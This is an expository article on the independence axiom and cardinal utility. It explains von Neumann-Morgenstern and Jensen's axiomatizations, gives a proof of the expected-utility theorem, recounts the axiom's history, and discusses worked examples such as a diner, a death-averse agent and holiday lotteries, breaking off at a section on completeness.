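# Is the independence axiom needed for a cardinal utility representation?

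## What makes a utility function cardinal

In economics and decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to the things an agent might choose, with higher numbers for things the agent prefers. If someone's utilities for three holidays are 10, 9 and 0, on an *ordinal* reading only the ranking matters, and 10, 2 and 1 would represent the same preferences. On a *cardinal* reading the gaps between the numbers also matter, so the second holiday is nearly as good as the first and the third is far worse.

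Early neoclassical economists relied on the cardinal reading of utility, for instance when they assumed that each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, describe how Vilfredo Pareto and his followers abandoned this reading in the first decades of the twentieth century, after finding that the theory of consumer demand needs only the order of utilities. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used an agent's ranking of gambles to derive a utility function that contains more information than an order. Their result depends on the independence axiom, which Machina (1985), in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*, calls "really the cornerstone of the theory", and which people in experiments violate in regular ways. Whether cardinal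 utility requires the axiom depends on what "cardinal" means and on whether the utilities are assigned to gambles or to outcomes.

### Preferences over lotteries

A *lottery* is a probability distribution over a fixed set of outcomes. A sure outcome is a lottery that gives that outcome probability 1. Given lotteries P and Q and a number a between 0 and 1, the *mixture* aP + (1 − a)Q is the lottery that gives P with probability a and Q with probability 1 − a. Only the overall chances of the outcomes count, so an even mixture of "steak for certain" and "an even chance of steak" is a 3/4 chance of steak.

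An agent's *preference relation* holds between lotteries P and Q when the agent likes P at least as much as Q. The agent is then indifferent between them if it also likes Q at least as much as P, and otherwise strictly prefers P. The relation is a *weak order* when it is complete (the agent can compare any two lotteries) and transitive (if the agent likes P at least as much as Q, and Q at least as much as R, it likes P at least as much as R).

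The *independence axiom* further requires that, for any lotteries P, Q and R and any probability a greater than 0, the agent prefers P to Q if and only if the agent prefers aP + (1 − a)R to aQ + (1 − a)R. The rationale is that both mixtures give R with probability 1 − a and differ only in whether they give P or Q otherwise, so R should not affect the comparison.

Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give a small example of preferences that violate independence. A diner faces lotteries over steak and some other dish, and always picks the one whose chance of steak is closest to 1/2. Let P be an even chance of steak, Q no chance of steak, and R steak for certain. The diner prefers P to Q. Mixing each half and half with R turns P into a 3/4 chance of steak and Q into a 1/2 chance, so the diner prefers the mixture containing Q. Independence requires the preference to stay the same when both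 lotteries are mixed with R in the same proportion.

### Numbers for lotteries

A function V on lotteries *represents* a preference relation if V(P) ≥ V(Q) exactly when the agent likes P at least as much as Q. The diner's preferences violate independence, but they are still represented by V(P) = −|p − 1/2|, where p is the chance of steak in lottery P.

The diner is one example of a general result. If there are finitely many outcomes and an agent's preferences over lotteries form a continuous weak order, then some V represents them. Continuity here means that small enough changes in the probabilities never overturn a strict preference. Economists usually credit the result to Gerard Debreu, who proved general versions of it in the 1950s, though Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, also cites 1940s work by Garrett Birkhoff, Samuel Eilenberg and Herman Wold.

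Every lottery whose probabilities are all rational numbers can be placed in a single infinite list, R1, R2, R3 and so on. Let V(P) be the sum of 1/2 if the agent strictly prefers P to R1, 1/4 if the agent strictly prefers P to R2, 1/8 for R3, and so on. If the agent is indifferent between P and Q, the same entries rank below both, so V(P) equals V(Q). If the agent prefers P to Q, every entry that ranks below Q also ranks below P, so V(P) is higher than V(Q) as long as at least one entry ranks below P but not below Q.

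If P is better than Q, some lottery with rational probabilities is worse than P and better than Q. Every lottery is worse than P, better than Q, or both, because anything at least as good as P is better than Q. By continuity, the set of lotteries worse than P and the set of lotteries better than Q are both open, meaning that each contains, along with any lottery, all lotteries close enough to it. The space of lotteries is connected, so two non-empty open sets cannot cover it without overlapping. The overlap is also open, so it contains a lottery with rational probabilities.

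None of this requires independence. The V from the construction may have jumps, but a theorem of Debreu's, which Fishburn reports, shows how to rescale it so that it is continuous. The result is also not limited to finitely many outcomes. *Expected Utility Without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1996) cites a theorem of Jean-Michel Grandmont's showing that a continuous weak order on lotteries over amounts of money has a continuous numerical index, without assuming independence.

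Without continuity, though, V may not exist, and informal statements of the result tend to leave this condition out (Machina's mentions only completeness and transitivity). Consider an agent who ranks lotteries over death, ordinary life and a prize by the chance of death, and uses the chance of the prize only to break ties. For each probability of death below 1, V would need an interval of values, running from its value with no chance of the prize to its value with the largest chance still available. Intervals for different probabilities of death could not overlap. But every interval contains a rational number, and there are more probabilities of death than rational numbers, so no V exists. Fishburn gives the same kind of counterexample for pairs of real numbers, and shows that a weak order in general needs a countable set of options with a member between any two options that the agent ranks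 apart, or tied with one of them.

The death-averse agent satisfies independence despite having no V. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one shrinks the differences in their chances of death and of the prize by the same factor, without changing the sign of either difference. So independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a weak order to have a V.

A V obtained this way is ordinal. Any increasing transformation of it, such as its cube or its exponential, ranks the lotteries the same way, so the agent's preferences don't single out one of these functions as the right one.

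### Numbers for outcomes

People who ask whether utility is cardinal usually mean a different function, u, which assigns numbers to outcomes. V already does this, since a sure outcome is a lottery, but its numbers for outcomes are as arbitrary as the rest of V and don't determine how the agent ranks lotteries with uncertain outcomes. To represent preferences over lotteries, u needs a rule that combines its values with probabilities.

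The familiar rule ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves distinguishes two easily confused terms. A function on lotteries *represents* an ordering if it orders the lotteries the same way. A function on outcomes *expectationally represents* the ordering if its expectation represents it.

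The diner has a V but no expectational u. Steak for certain and the other dish for certain are equally far from a 1/2 chance of steak, so the diner is indifferent between them, and u would have to assign both dishes the same number. Every lottery over the two dishes would then have the same expected utility, but the diner is not indifferent among these lotteries.

According to Machina, completeness, transitivity and continuity guarantee a continuous function V that represents preferences over lotteries, and independence adds the requirement that V, or some increasing transformation of V, be linear in the probabilities. With three outcomes, the lotteries can be drawn as a triangle. An agent who maximizes expected utility has straight, parallel indifference curves in this triangle, whereas a continuous V alone allows curves that bend.

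Every agent can be given an expected utility if the utility of an outcome may depend on the lottery it comes from. If each outcome of a lottery P has utility V(P), the expected utility of P is also V(P). The working paper *Partition Dependent Expected Utility* points out that a model this permissive has no testable implications beyond the preferences being a weak order that some function represents. A useful u must assign an outcome the same value in every lottery.

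### Relative and absolute cardinality

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that, under their axioms, there is a utility function u whose expectation represents the preferences. It also shows that any other function whose expectation represents them is a *positive affine transformation* of u, which multiplies u by a positive number and adds a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. These transformations can change the size of the gaps in utility between outcomes but preserve their ratios, so a gap that is twice as large as another stays twice as large.

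After the war, economists argued over whether the theorem made utility cardinal again. Baccelli and Mongin think many of them missed a distinction. They call a utility function *absolutely cardinal* if it is unique up to positive affine transformation whatever form the representation takes, and *relatively cardinal* if it is unique to that degree only given a particular form, such as expected utility. The theorem's u is only relatively cardinal. The axioms all concern an ordering of lotteries, so expected utility, as a function on lotteries, is as ordinal as any other V, and its exponential represents the same ordering. Since expected utility would be absolutely cardinal if u were, u is not absolutely cardinal either.

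A worked case makes this less abstract. Let u give 1, 0.6 and 0 to outcomes A, B and C, and suppose the agent maximizes expected u. Define v as exp(u), that is, the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power u. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. So if a lottery gives the three outcomes probabilities p, q and r,

exp(p·u(A) + q·u(B) + r·u(C)) = v(A)^p × v(B)^q × v(C)^r.

The right-hand side is the probability-weighted *geometric mean* of v, which is the product of the values of v, each raised to the power of its probability. The left-hand side is an increasing function of expected u. Expected u and the geometric mean of v therefore rank all lotteries over A, B and C the same way.

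| | u | v = exp(u) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.718 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.822 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| Even chance of A or C, by arithmetic mean | 0.5 | 1.859 |
| Even chance of A or C, by geometric mean | – | 1.649 |

But v is not an affine transformation of u. The step from C to B is 0.6 of the distance from C to A on the u scale but about 0.48 of it on the v scale. It is therefore larger than the step from B to A in u (0.6 against 0.4) and smaller in v (0.82 against 0.90). Ranking gambles by expectation also works for u but can fail for v. The agent prefers B for certain to an even chance of A or C, since 0.6 exceeds the gamble's expected u of 0.5. Comparing geometric means of v gives the same ranking, but comparing expectations of v reverses it, with 1.859 for the gamble and 1.822 for B.

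The function u is not arbitrary, because it encodes facts about the agent's preferences. For example, the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 0.6 chance of A and a 0.4 chance of C. Both functions encode this indifference, u as a ratio of differences and v as a ratio of differences between logarithms. The theorist chooses only which function to use. The permitted changes also differ in the geometric form, where one may raise v to a positive power or multiply it by a positive number, but adding 5 to all its values would give a function that no longer represents the indifference. Baccelli and Mongin accordingly fault both those who called the theorem's u ordinal and those who took it for absolutely cardinal, because relative cardinality is still much more restrictive than ordinality.

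The same point applies to proposals to change the averaging rule. The forum post *Should we maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility?* suggests treating the geometric mean as another way of averaging, not as another utility function. This makes sense if something other than choice among lotteries has already fixed the utilities, for example if they stand for wealth. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean then changes which lotteries rank higher. If the utilities only represent a ranking of lotteries, taking their logarithms undoes the switch.

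### Three meanings of "cardinal"

People call a utility function "cardinal" in three different senses. One is that the function is unique up to affine transformation within a stated form of representation.

Some mean that the function measures *preference differences*, or how much more the agent prefers one option to a second than a third to a fourth. Baccelli and Mongin, following an argument that Luce and Raiffa made in 1957, deny that differences in expected utility can be read this way. Suppose the agent prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of y or x. Then ½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(y) + ½u(x), and rearranging gives u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z). This doesn't show that the agent prefers w to x by more than y to z, because the axioms describe the agent's attitude to risk, not preference differences. Take someone for whom the step from nothing to 50 euros is exactly as much of an improvement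 as the step from 50 to 100, but who dislikes gambling and values 50 euros for certain the same as a 0.6 chance of 100. If nothing has utility 0 and 100 euros has utility 1, then 50 euros has an expected utility of 0.6, but a measure of this person's preference differences would put it at 0.5.

An ordinal function gives some information about differences. If a is better than b and b better than c, then the difference between a and c exceeds the difference between a and b under every increasing transformation. Baccelli (2023), in *Ordinal utility differences*, shows that with four options in a strict ranking, the order alone settles how the difference between one given pair compares with the difference between the other two in two thirds of the possible rankings. It leaves the comparison open where the two stretches lie end to end or partly overlap. The steps from C to B and from B to A in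 the table lie end to end, which is why u and v could order them differently. On Baccelli's analysis, a cardinal measure of preference differences settles the comparison in every case. Even then the cardinality is relative, because if differences in u order the preference differences correctly, so do ratios of exp(u).

This gap between meanings was central to a dispute in ethics. The economist John Harsanyi argued from the axioms of expected utility that overall good is a sum of individual utilities, and took this as a defence of utilitarianism. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that he had shown nothing about sums of well-being, because the axioms do not establish that the function whose expected value represents preferences also measures how well off people are. Greaves defends Harsanyi. She argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not pick out one definite cardinal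 quantity, so he was free to define them by reference to lotteries. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) later conceded that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory that John Broome and Mathias Risse had pointed to, but he did not find in it a compelling normative reason for cardinal utility. Either way, the axioms, including independence, do not by themselves link u to well-being. If Greaves is right, making that link is a decision about what "well-being" means.

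The remaining meaning places the strongest requirements on choice. It defines a cardinal utility function as the function whose *expectation* the agent maximizes. Such a function is unique up to affine transformation within the expected-utility form, but a theory might also determine u up to affine transformation while combining it with probabilities by a rule that no function's expectation can reproduce.

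"Is independence needed for cardinal utility?" is therefore several questions. Independence is not needed for a function V on lotteries, which is ordinal anyway. It is needed for a u whose expectation the agent maximizes, because the expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the expected utilities of its parts, so a common part R adds the same amount to both sides of a comparison and cancels. The remaining questions about such a u are which other axioms it requires and whether conditions that look weaker than independence can replace it. For uniqueness within a form, the question is whether some rule other than the expectation fixes u just as tightly for agents who violate independence. For preference differences, it is whether they can be measured without relying on independence, or without using lotteries at all. The last question is whether any single function on outcomes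 describes an agent who fits none of these forms, or whether only a V on lotteries does.

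## How von Neumann, Morgenstern and Jensen derive utility from lotteries

Any axioms that guarantee a utility function whose expectation the agent maximizes must imply independence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms guarantee such a function, but they do not state independence in the first edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), in the second (1947), which added the proof of the theorem, or in the third (1953). Fishburn and Wakker write in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* that this absence caused great confusion, although the mathematics is correct. Independence is absent because of the objects that von Neumann and Morgenstern chose to mix.

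### Mixtures of indifference classes

Economists now usually state the axioms for preferences over lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stated theirs for objects that they called "utilities", which were not yet numbers. Each of these objects corresponds to an *indifference class*, the set of all lotteries that the agent considers exactly as good as a given lottery P. If [P] denotes this class, then [P] = [P′] whenever the agent is indifferent between P and P′.

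In these terms, the original axioms are as follows. Of any two different classes, one is better than the other, and "better" is transitive. If [P] is better than [Q], then every mixture of the two is worse than [P] and better than [Q]. If [P] is better than [Q] and [Q] is better than [R], then some mixture of [P] and [R] is better than [Q], and some other mixture of them is worse than [Q]. Finally, mixing obeys the arithmetic of chances. The order of the parts makes no difference, and a two-stage mixture equals the one-stage mixture with the same overall probabilities:

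a(b[P] + (1 − b)[Q]) + (1 − a)[Q] = ab[P] + (1 − ab)[Q].

The condition that a mixture ranks between its parts comes closest to independence but is weaker. An agent whose indifference curves in the triangle of lotteries are straight but not parallel satisfies this condition and violates independence.

The missing strength comes from the expression a[P] + (1 − a)[Q]. Mixing with probabilities is originally an operation on lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern extended it to classes, arguing that if one can combine events with probabilities, one must be able to do the same with the utilities attached to them. The mixture a[P] + (1 − a)[Q] is naturally defined as the class containing the lottery aP + (1 − a)Q. But [P] may have many members, and the definition picks out a single class only if every member leads to the same result. That requires a *substitution condition*: if the agent is indifferent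 between P and P′, then it is also indifferent between aP + (1 − a)Q and aP′ + (1 − a)Q. As Fishburn and Wakker point out, this is the independence axiom, stated for indifference.

The definition fails for the diner who wants the chance of steak to be as close as possible to 1/2. This diner is indifferent between steak for certain and the other dish for certain, so the two belong to the same class. Suppose we mix this class half and half with the class of the other dish. If we use the other dish to represent the first class, the result is the other dish for certain, and no lottery is worse for the diner. If we use steak instead, the result is an even chance of steak, which is the diner's favourite lottery. The mixture of the two classes is therefore undefined, so using this notation already excludes the diner's preferences before any axiom is applied.

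Using indifference classes also makes the assumption hard to notice. When the agent is indifferent between P and P′, the classes [P] and [P′] are equal, so the substitution condition seems only to replace a thing with itself.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utilities to physical quantities such as mass. Adding masses makes sense because replacing one object with another of the same mass never changes the total mass. This is an undisputed empirical fact, whereas experiments have found many people who violate the substitution condition for lotteries.

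### Finding the axiom

Norman Dalkey may have been the first to see the hidden assumption. In a December 1949 memo for the RAND Corporation, he interpreted the "utilities" as indifference classes and noted that this required a further axiom. Under this axiom, if two different objects have the same utility, then combining each with the same third object, at the same probabilities, must give two options of equal utility. Few people noticed the memo, but the French economist Edmond Malinvaud made the same point in print in 1952.

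By then, several people had realized that expected-utility maximization implies the axiom and were already using it. The statistician Herman Rubin stated a version for "at least as good as" in a 1949 working paper. The economist Jacob Marschak and the mathematician John Nash published versions for indifference in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*. Neither cited a source or claimed to have invented it, and Fishburn and Wakker suspect that Marschak's colleagues all knew it.

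Marschak told the economist Paul Samuelson about the axiom in 1950, and Samuelson then corresponded about it with the statistician Leonard Savage. In 1948, Savage and Milton Friedman had claimed that expected utility follows if a mixture of lotteries always ranks between the lotteries it combines. Samuelson convinced Savage that this was wrong and that the result needs the full independence axiom. Savage convinced Samuelson that the axiom was a reasonable demand on preferences, at first with an argument about bets that a bookmaker could exploit. Savage later adapted the axiom to choices where no probabilities are given, as the *sure-thing principle*.

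Later writers often credited Samuelson with the axiom, as an editorial note in *Econometrica* had done. In the preface to their third edition, von Neumann and Morgenstern called it the "Samuelson-Malinvaud 'independence axiom'" and wrote that their discussion of "natural operations" covered the ideas behind it. Fishburn and Wakker mainly credit Marschak with its modern form.

The mathematics behind these derivations goes back to around 1930, when Mitio Nagumo, Andrey Kolmogorov and Bruno de Finetti studied generalized averages. To compute one, apply an increasing function u to each number, take the ordinary average, and apply the inverse of u. If u is the logarithm, the result is the geometric mean. De Finetti showed that an average has this form if it meets some regularity conditions and if two distributions with equal averages still have equal averages after each is mixed, in the same proportion,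 with the same third distribution. If the "average" of a lottery over money is the sure amount that the agent values the same as the lottery, de Finetti's mixing condition is the substitution condition, and u is the agent's utility function. De Finetti did not mention this connection with choice under risk, although he published an early version of his well-known argument about coherent betting in the same year.

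### The argument from mutual exclusiveness

Economists had good reason to doubt that an option's utility is the sum of the utilities of its parts, because goods can affect one another's value. A left shoe is worth more to someone who has a right shoe, and an apple may be worth less to someone who already has plenty of pears. If the value of a basket of goods is not the sum of the values of its contents, it is not obvious why a lottery's value should be a weighted sum of the values of its outcomes.

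Von Neumann and Morgenstern justified their axiom that a mixture lies between its parts by stressing that the alternatives in a mixture are "mutually exclusive, so that no possibility of complementarity and the like exists". For example, someone who will get either a left shoe or a right shoe, with equal probability, will never have the pair. Samuelson (1952), in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom*, attributed his acceptance of independence to "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'", and found this argument more convincing than the one about bookmakers.

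The same reasoning supports independence. If chance selects P or Q, the person does not also get R, so R cannot make either of them more or less useful. Mixing in R should therefore leave their ranking unchanged.

This removes the reason that applies to shoes, but R could also matter in ways that do not depend on having two outcomes together. The diner never gets both dishes but may enjoy the suspense. A cautious person may care about the spread of a lottery's outcomes or whether it guarantees a minimum, and both depend on all of the outcomes and their chances. The argument establishes independence only with the added premise that a lottery has no value beyond what it offers in each case separately, which a critic of independence is likely to deny.

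Examples that make the axiom look obvious tend to support only a weaker principle, *dominance*, which says that replacing a final outcome with a better one improves a prospect. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, starts with a coin toss between a trip to Freedonia and a trip to Sylvania. A second prospect is the same, except that the traveller also gets some extra money if the trip is to Freedonia. Other things equal, the second prospect is better, but dominance is enough to explain why. The philosopher Lara Buchak accepts a dominance principle while defending some violations of independence. Independence also covers cases where P and Q are themselves lotteries, and the spread of the whole mixture can then give a cautious agent a reason to reverse its ranking of them.

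Fishburn and Wakker explain the axiom's appeal in a similar way. One can think of aP + (1 − a)R as a package with two slots, one holding P and the other R. Independence then seems hard to reject, because it requires that putting something better into a slot makes the package better. The requirement is stronger than it seems, because "better" in the slot means better in the agent's ranking of whole lotteries, and the requirement must hold for every value of a.

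### Jensen's axioms

The version of the theorem in most common use today comes from the economist N. E. Jensen, who published it in 1967. It concerns an agent's preferences over lotteries, not classes. As Gustafsson presents them, Jensen's axioms are:

- *Weak order.* The agent's preferences are complete and transitive.
- *Independence.* If the agent prefers P to Q, then for every lottery R and every probability a strictly between 0 and 1, it prefers aP + (1 − a)R to aQ + (1 − a)R.
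- *Continuity.* If the agent prefers P to Q and Q to R, then there are probabilities a and b strictly between 0 and 1 such that it prefers aP + (1 − a)R to Q, and prefers Q to bP + (1 − b)R.

An agent satisfies all of these axioms if and only if some utility function on outcomes represents its preferences by expected utility. Independence is assumed here only for strict preference, and only in the direction from the lotteries being mixed to their mixtures. The indifference case and the converse follow in the course of the proof.

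Continuity means that if someone prefers P to Q and Q to R, they still prefer P to Q when P is mixed with a small enough chance of R, and still prefer Q to R when R is mixed with a small enough chance of P. Most people's preferences seem to satisfy this even for extreme outcomes. For example, someone might cross a road to pick up a modest prize despite the small risk of being killed.

### The proof

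*Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026) gives a version of the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every logical step. The argument is short enough to follow on paper. Assume that there are finitely many outcomes and that the agent is not indifferent among all of them. Let B be a best outcome and W a worst one, and let M(a) be the lottery aB + (1 − a)W. Below, one lottery is "better" than another if the agent strictly prefers it.

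The proof first shows *monotonicity*, meaning that if P is better than Q, a mixture of the two with a larger chance of P is better than one with a smaller chance of P. Let N be the mixture aP + (1 − a)Q, with a greater than 0. Since P is better than Q, independence implies that N is better than aQ + (1 − a)Q, which is Q. (If a is 1, N is P, so this is immediate.) Since N is better than Q, independence also implies that N, which equals cN + (1 − c)N, is better than cN + (1 − c)Q for any c strictly between 0 and 1. This last lottery gives P with probability ca, which can be any positive number below a. So N is better than every mixture with a smaller chance of P. So far, the proof has used only independence.

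The next step, *calibration*, is to show that each lottery P that is no better than B and no worse than W is level with M(a) for exactly one a. If P is level with B or W, then a is 1 or 0, respectively. Otherwise, by monotonicity, M(a) gets steadily better as a goes from 0 to 1, starting worse than P and ending better. Completeness ensures that the agent can compare each M(a) with P. So there is a threshold a* such that M(a) is worse than P whenever a is below a* and better than P whenever a is above it.

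To show that the agent is indifferent between P and M(a*), suppose first that M(a*) were better than P. Since P is better than W, continuity would provide a mixture of M(a*) and W that is still better than P. But that mixture is M(a) for some a below a*, and all of those are worse than P. If M(a*) were worse than P, mixing in a little of B would lead to the same kind of contradiction. By completeness, then, the agent is indifferent between the two. No other a works, because monotonicity makes M(a) better or worse than M(a*), and by transitivity it is then also better or worse than P.

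An agent who ranks lotteries by the chance of death, and uses the chance of a prize only to break ties, shows why calibration needs continuity. Let B be the prize, W death and P ordinary life. Every M(a) with a below 1 carries some risk of death, so the agent ranks it below P, but M(1) is the prize and ranks above P. The ranking jumps at a* = 1, and no mixture is exactly as good as P.

V(P) denotes the calibrating probability of P. By monotonicity and transitivity, P is better than Q exactly when V(P) is greater than V(Q), so V represents the preferences. This does not yet make V an expected utility. The diner has such a V, although no expected utility represents the diner's preferences. Here B is an even chance of steak and W is no steak. The diner is indifferent between a 3/4 chance of steak and a 1/4 chance. The 1/4 chance is the even mixture of B and W, so the 3/4 chance has a V of 1/2.

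The proof therefore needs the *substitution condition*, which is not among Jensen's axioms. Suppose the agent were indifferent between P and Q but preferred aP + (1 − a)R to aQ + (1 − a)R. Some lottery S is better than both P and Q or worse than both. If S is better, mixing a chance b of S into Q gives Q′ = bS + (1 − b)Q, which is better than Q by monotonicity and therefore better than P by transitivity. By independence, aQ′ + (1 − a)R is then better than aP + (1 − a)R for every b above 0.

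But aQ′ + (1 − a)R is also a mixture of two other lotteries: aS + (1 − a)R with probability b, and aQ + (1 − a)R with probability 1 − b. The first is better than aP + (1 − a)R by independence, and the second is worse by assumption. By continuity, the mixture is therefore worse than aP + (1 − a)R for some b, which contradicts the previous paragraph. If S is worse than P and Q, the same argument works with a chance of S mixed into P.

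With substitution in hand, *linearity* takes a few lines. P is level with M(V(P)), and Q is level with M(V(Q)). Replacing first P and then Q in a mixture leaves the agent indifferent each time, so

aP + (1 − a)Q is level with aM(V(P)) + (1 − a)M(V(Q)).

The lottery on the right contains only B and W, and its chance of B is aV(P) + (1 − a)V(Q). Since the calibrating probability is unique,

V(aP + (1 − a)Q) = aV(P) + (1 − a)V(Q).

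Calibration gives each outcome a value, because every outcome lies between B and W, and the derivation above shows that any mixture of lotteries with a value has one too. One can build every lottery over finitely many outcomes by mixing in one sure outcome at a time, a fact that Parsert and Kaliszyk prove separately. Let u(x) be the value of getting outcome x for certain. If P gives outcomes x1, …, xn with probabilities p1, …, pn, then

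V(P) = p1·u(x1) + … + pn·u(xn),

which is expected utility.

It remains to show *uniqueness*. Let f be any other function on lotteries that represents the preferences and is linear in the probabilities. The agent is indifferent between P and M(V(P)), so f gives both the same value. By linearity,

f(P) = V(P)·f(B) + (1 − V(P))·f(W) = f(W) + (f(B) − f(W))·V(P).

B is better than W, so f(B) − f(W) is positive, and f is a positive affine transformation of V. Every such transformation of V is also a valid utility function, since it changes all expected utilities in the same way. This part of the argument uses no further axioms. Once the theorist assigns numbers to two lotteries of unequal rank, the utilities of all other lotteries are determined.

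Assuming a best and a worst outcome is convenient but not necessary. Without them, one can take any two lotteries B and W, with B better than W, and assign them utilities 1 and 0. For a lottery P better than B, one finds the probability c at which B is as good as cP + (1 − c)W. Linearity requires 1 = c·V(P), so V(P) = 1/c. If P is worse than W, one finds the c at which W is as good as cB + (1 − c)P, and V(P) = −c/(1 − c).

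### Calibrating three holidays

Suppose someone prefers a holiday in the Alps to one at a lake, and prefers the lake to staying at home. We can set u(Alps) = 1 and u(home) = 0, then find u(lake) by offering a choice between the lake for certain and a gamble between the Alps and home. The person takes the lake if the gamble gives a 0.5 chance of the Alps, but takes the gamble if the chance is 0.95. Suppose we narrow the range and find that they are indifferent at 0.9. Then u(lake) is 0.9, and multiplying the three utilities by 10 gives 10 for the Alps, 9 for the lake and 0 for home.

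This one answer settles how the person ranks every lottery over the three holidays. Consider these two:

| | Alps | Lake | Home | Equivalent chance of the Alps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.68 |
| Q | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73 |

P offers a better chance of the Alps, and Q a smaller risk of staying at home. Substitution replaces each chance of the lake with chances of the Alps and home. P becomes a 0.68 chance of the Alps and Q a 0.73 chance, with home otherwise, so by monotonicity the person prefers Q. Someone who ranks the holidays in the same order but is indifferent between the lake and a 0.6 chance of the Alps, with home otherwise, would prefer P, because P would become a 0.62 chance of the Alps and Q a 0.52 chance. Someone whose u(lake) is 0.8 would be indifferent between P and Q.

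The ranking of the holidays alone could not distinguish these two people. The 0.9 describes how the person chooses among gambles, but this doesn't establish whether it also measures strength of preference.

Independence also implies that utilities measured with different reference outcomes are consistent. Suppose the person values a camping trip the same as a 0.45 chance of the Alps, with home otherwise. If the next gamble is between the lake, whose utility is 0.9, and home, they should value camping the same as a 0.5 chance of the lake, since 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Someone who violates independence may give a different probability. Each set of reference outcomes may still yield a scale, but the scales need not agree.

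### Differences between the two systems

Both systems lead to the same kind of utility function, but each proves some of what the other assumes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that a mixture lies between its parts, which follows in Jensen's system from independence through monotonicity. The substitution condition, which von Neumann and Morgenstern take for granted when they mix classes, can also be derived in Jensen's system. Jensen assumes the strict form of independence, which follows from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem because the theorem shows that utility is linear.

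Starting from lotteries has a practical advantage, because an experimenter can offer someone two lotteries and see which they choose, but cannot offer an indifference class. For this reason Fishburn and Wakker, agreeing with a remark by Marschak, call the choice to start from classes unfortunate. When someone's choices violate independence, we can identify which axiom has failed in Jensen's system, whereas in the older system the mixtures in the axioms are undefined.

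Von Neumann and Morgenstern need an axiom to equate a two-stage gamble with a one-stage gamble that has the same overall chances. The newer system defines lotteries as probability distributions, which makes the two gambles the same lottery, so the assumption is hidden in the definition. Someone who prefers uncertainty to be resolved in two stages, or in one, would violate the older axiom, but the newer system cannot represent this preference.

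Whether independence is stated for strict preference or for indifference matters less, as long as preferences are continuous. Fishburn and Wakker list versions for strict preference, for indifference and for "at least as good as", and note that all are equivalent given suitable ordering and continuity conditions. Without continuity, one version can hold while another fails.

A variant of the death-averse agent uses the chance of the prize to break ties only when there is some risk of death. It is therefore indifferent between the prize for certain and ordinary life for certain. But it prefers an even chance of the prize or death to an even chance of ordinary life or death, so it violates the substitution condition. It still satisfies Jensen's independence axiom. It prefers one lottery to another only if the first has a lower risk of death, or an equal, positive risk of death and a higher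 chance of the prize, and these differences remain when both lotteries are mixed with a third in the same proportion.

If the diner breaks ties in favour of more steak, the diner is never indifferent between two different lotteries. The substitution condition then holds trivially, but the diner still violates independence for strict preference in the same way as before. Jensen's continuity axiom is strong enough to derive the indifference version of independence from the strict version, but not the reverse. In 1953, Israel Herstein and John Milnor assumed only the indifference version, and only for 50–50 mixtures, so they needed a stronger form of continuity.

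## Which axioms for lotteries can be weakened or dropped

Herstein and Milnor assumed a weaker independence axiom than Jensen and derived the same kind of utility function. Preferences that satisfy their axioms still satisfy Jensen's independence axiom in full, because any preferences with an expected-utility representation satisfy all of Jensen's axioms.

To see this, let U(P) be the expected utility of lottery P, and suppose that U represents the agent's preferences. The preferences are a weak order because ≥ is complete and transitive on the real numbers. Independence holds because the common part of two mixtures cancels when we compare their expected utilities. For continuity, suppose that U(P) > U(Q) > U(R). As a goes from 0 to 1, U(aP + (1 − a)R) rises linearly from U(R) to U(P), so it is below U(Q) when a is close to 0 and above it when a is close to 1.

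Independence is necessary for representing an agent as maximizing the expectation of a utility function u, and so are completeness, transitivity and continuity. Preferences that violate any of these axioms require a different form of representation.

### Without continuity

The agent who ranks lotteries by the chance of death, and uses the chance of a prize to break ties, satisfies every axiom except continuity. No single V represents these preferences, but two functions on outcomes together do. The first assigns 0 to death and 1 to both ordinary life and the prize. The second assigns 1 to the prize and 0 to the other two outcomes. The agent compares lotteries by the expected value of the first function and uses the second only to break ties.

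This kind of representation is *lexicographic*, like the order of words in a dictionary. *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2015) credits Hausner and Wendel with showing in 1952 that the expected-utility theorem still gives a representation of this kind when continuity is dropped. With three outcomes, two functions are always enough. The first leaves ties along parallel lines in the triangle of lotteries, and the second ranks the lotteries on each line.

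The first function is unique up to positive affine transformation, like an ordinary expected utility. The second is less tightly fixed. It is used only to compare lotteries with the same expected value under the first function, so adding any multiple of the first function to it leaves the ranking unchanged. Adding five times the first, for instance, gives death 0, ordinary life 5 and the prize 6. The relative size of the second function's two gaps, from death to ordinary life and from ordinary life to the prize, is therefore arbitrary. No chance of the prize makes up for any extra risk of death, so there is no rate of exchange between them in the agent's preferences for the function to represent.

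For agents who satisfy full independence, the choice of continuity axiom matters little. *Mixture continuity*, the version Herstein and Milnor used, requires the set of probabilities a for which aP + (1 − a)Q is at least as good as R to be closed, meaning that it contains its limit points, and likewise the set for which the mixture is at most as good as R. *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021) shows that a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence has a linear representation if it also satisfies mixture continuity, the Archimedean axiom that Jensen used, or a weakened form of a condition of Herman Wold's.

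### Without completeness

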